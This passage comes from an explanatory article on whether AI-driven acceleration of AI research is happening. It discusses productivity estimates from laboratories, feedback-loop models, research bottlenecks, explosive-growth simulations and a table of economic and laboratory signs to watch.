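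METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. It also says that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the likely bottlenecks, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The numbers show which quantities to watch and make it plausible that the loop is below the threshold today, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty.

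### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work. It also says that no system can yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that such a system isn't inevitable.

The figures all show increases but measure different things. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model was about four times. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are the weakest of these measures, because AI may write longer programs or engineers may use it for work that wasn't worth doing before.

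Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because research needs computing power for experiments. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. If research effort rises with the cube root of human productivity, people who work four times as fast raise it only 1.6-fold. Doubling it would require them to work eight times as fast, or even faster if experiments and people are poor substitutes for each other. Reports of fourfold gains are therefore compatible with a much smaller increase in the pace of AI progress.

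In tests of what AI can do alone, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish their AI systems' performance on real training problems, their spending on inference for research, and the results of randomised trials. A trial would be especially useful because it could compare researchers who have a newer model with similar researchers who have an older one.

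### False alarms and misses

Fast progress on its own doesn't show that the loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects die out. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. If it were 1.1 and each cycle took six months, a 1% improvement would lead to a 2.6% improvement five years later. Over the first year or two, ordinary variation between models could easily hide the change.

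The feedback may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that both use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the total, AI can at most double overall efficiency, even if it cuts the computing power that one process needs to zero. This is similar to the effect of weak links in production. AI might therefore cause a spurt of progress that stops at the first part of research it can't improve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers at once, but some research has to happen in sequence. Even a thousand researchers would have to wait for the result of one experiment before starting another that depends on it.

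Even a lasting acceleration might not reach the economy quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. Program optimisation and much of mathematics are easy to check automatically, but running a hospital is not. AI could improve extremely fast at easily checked work with little effect on GDP. A warning based only on progress in the laboratories would then be wrong about growth, but not necessarily about safety, since the skills Kokotajlo considers dangerous may differ from those that raise output.

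Higher economic output can also strengthen the loop by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this second channel. Growth becomes explosive if the extra money and the spread of progress between research fields together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved, so it doesn't contradict the finding that today's loop is too weak. If the simulation is right, though, the share of research automated outside software would be worth measuring even while it is small.

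The same channel already operates within single companies, where revenue and investors' money pay for more chips. The signs will therefore not necessarily appear in laboratories before they appear in markets. Investors can finance research because they expect it to succeed, so spending and share prices may rise before the loop is strong, and may fall again if it weakens.

The table puts the signs in a rough order, assuming that the feedback begins in the laboratories.

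| Sign | When it should move | Reading so far | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Whenever investors become convinced, possibly first | High, but not decisively outside the old range | A rise of several points in many countries without higher inflation or deficits |
| Gain in AI research from better AI | Before the pace of AI progress changes | Roughly 9% per index point, from engineers' reports | More than 15% per point, measured in trials |
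| Inference as a share of research spending | Alongside the gain in research | Not published | About half or more, with research still speeding up |
| Pace of improvement in algorithms | Once the loop is strong | Estimates range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year | A pace that keeps rising while staff and computing power stop growing |
| AI companies' revenue | When better models reach customers | Around threefold growth a year | Revenue still tripling after it reaches 1% of GDP |
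| Capital share along the supply chain | As machines take over production | Flat or slightly falling in electronics | A sustained rise towards 100% |
| Growth of total output | Years before the decisive events for Christiano, possibly after them for Kokotajlo | Near its historical average | Growth of 7% or more in a rich economy that isn't recovering from a slump |
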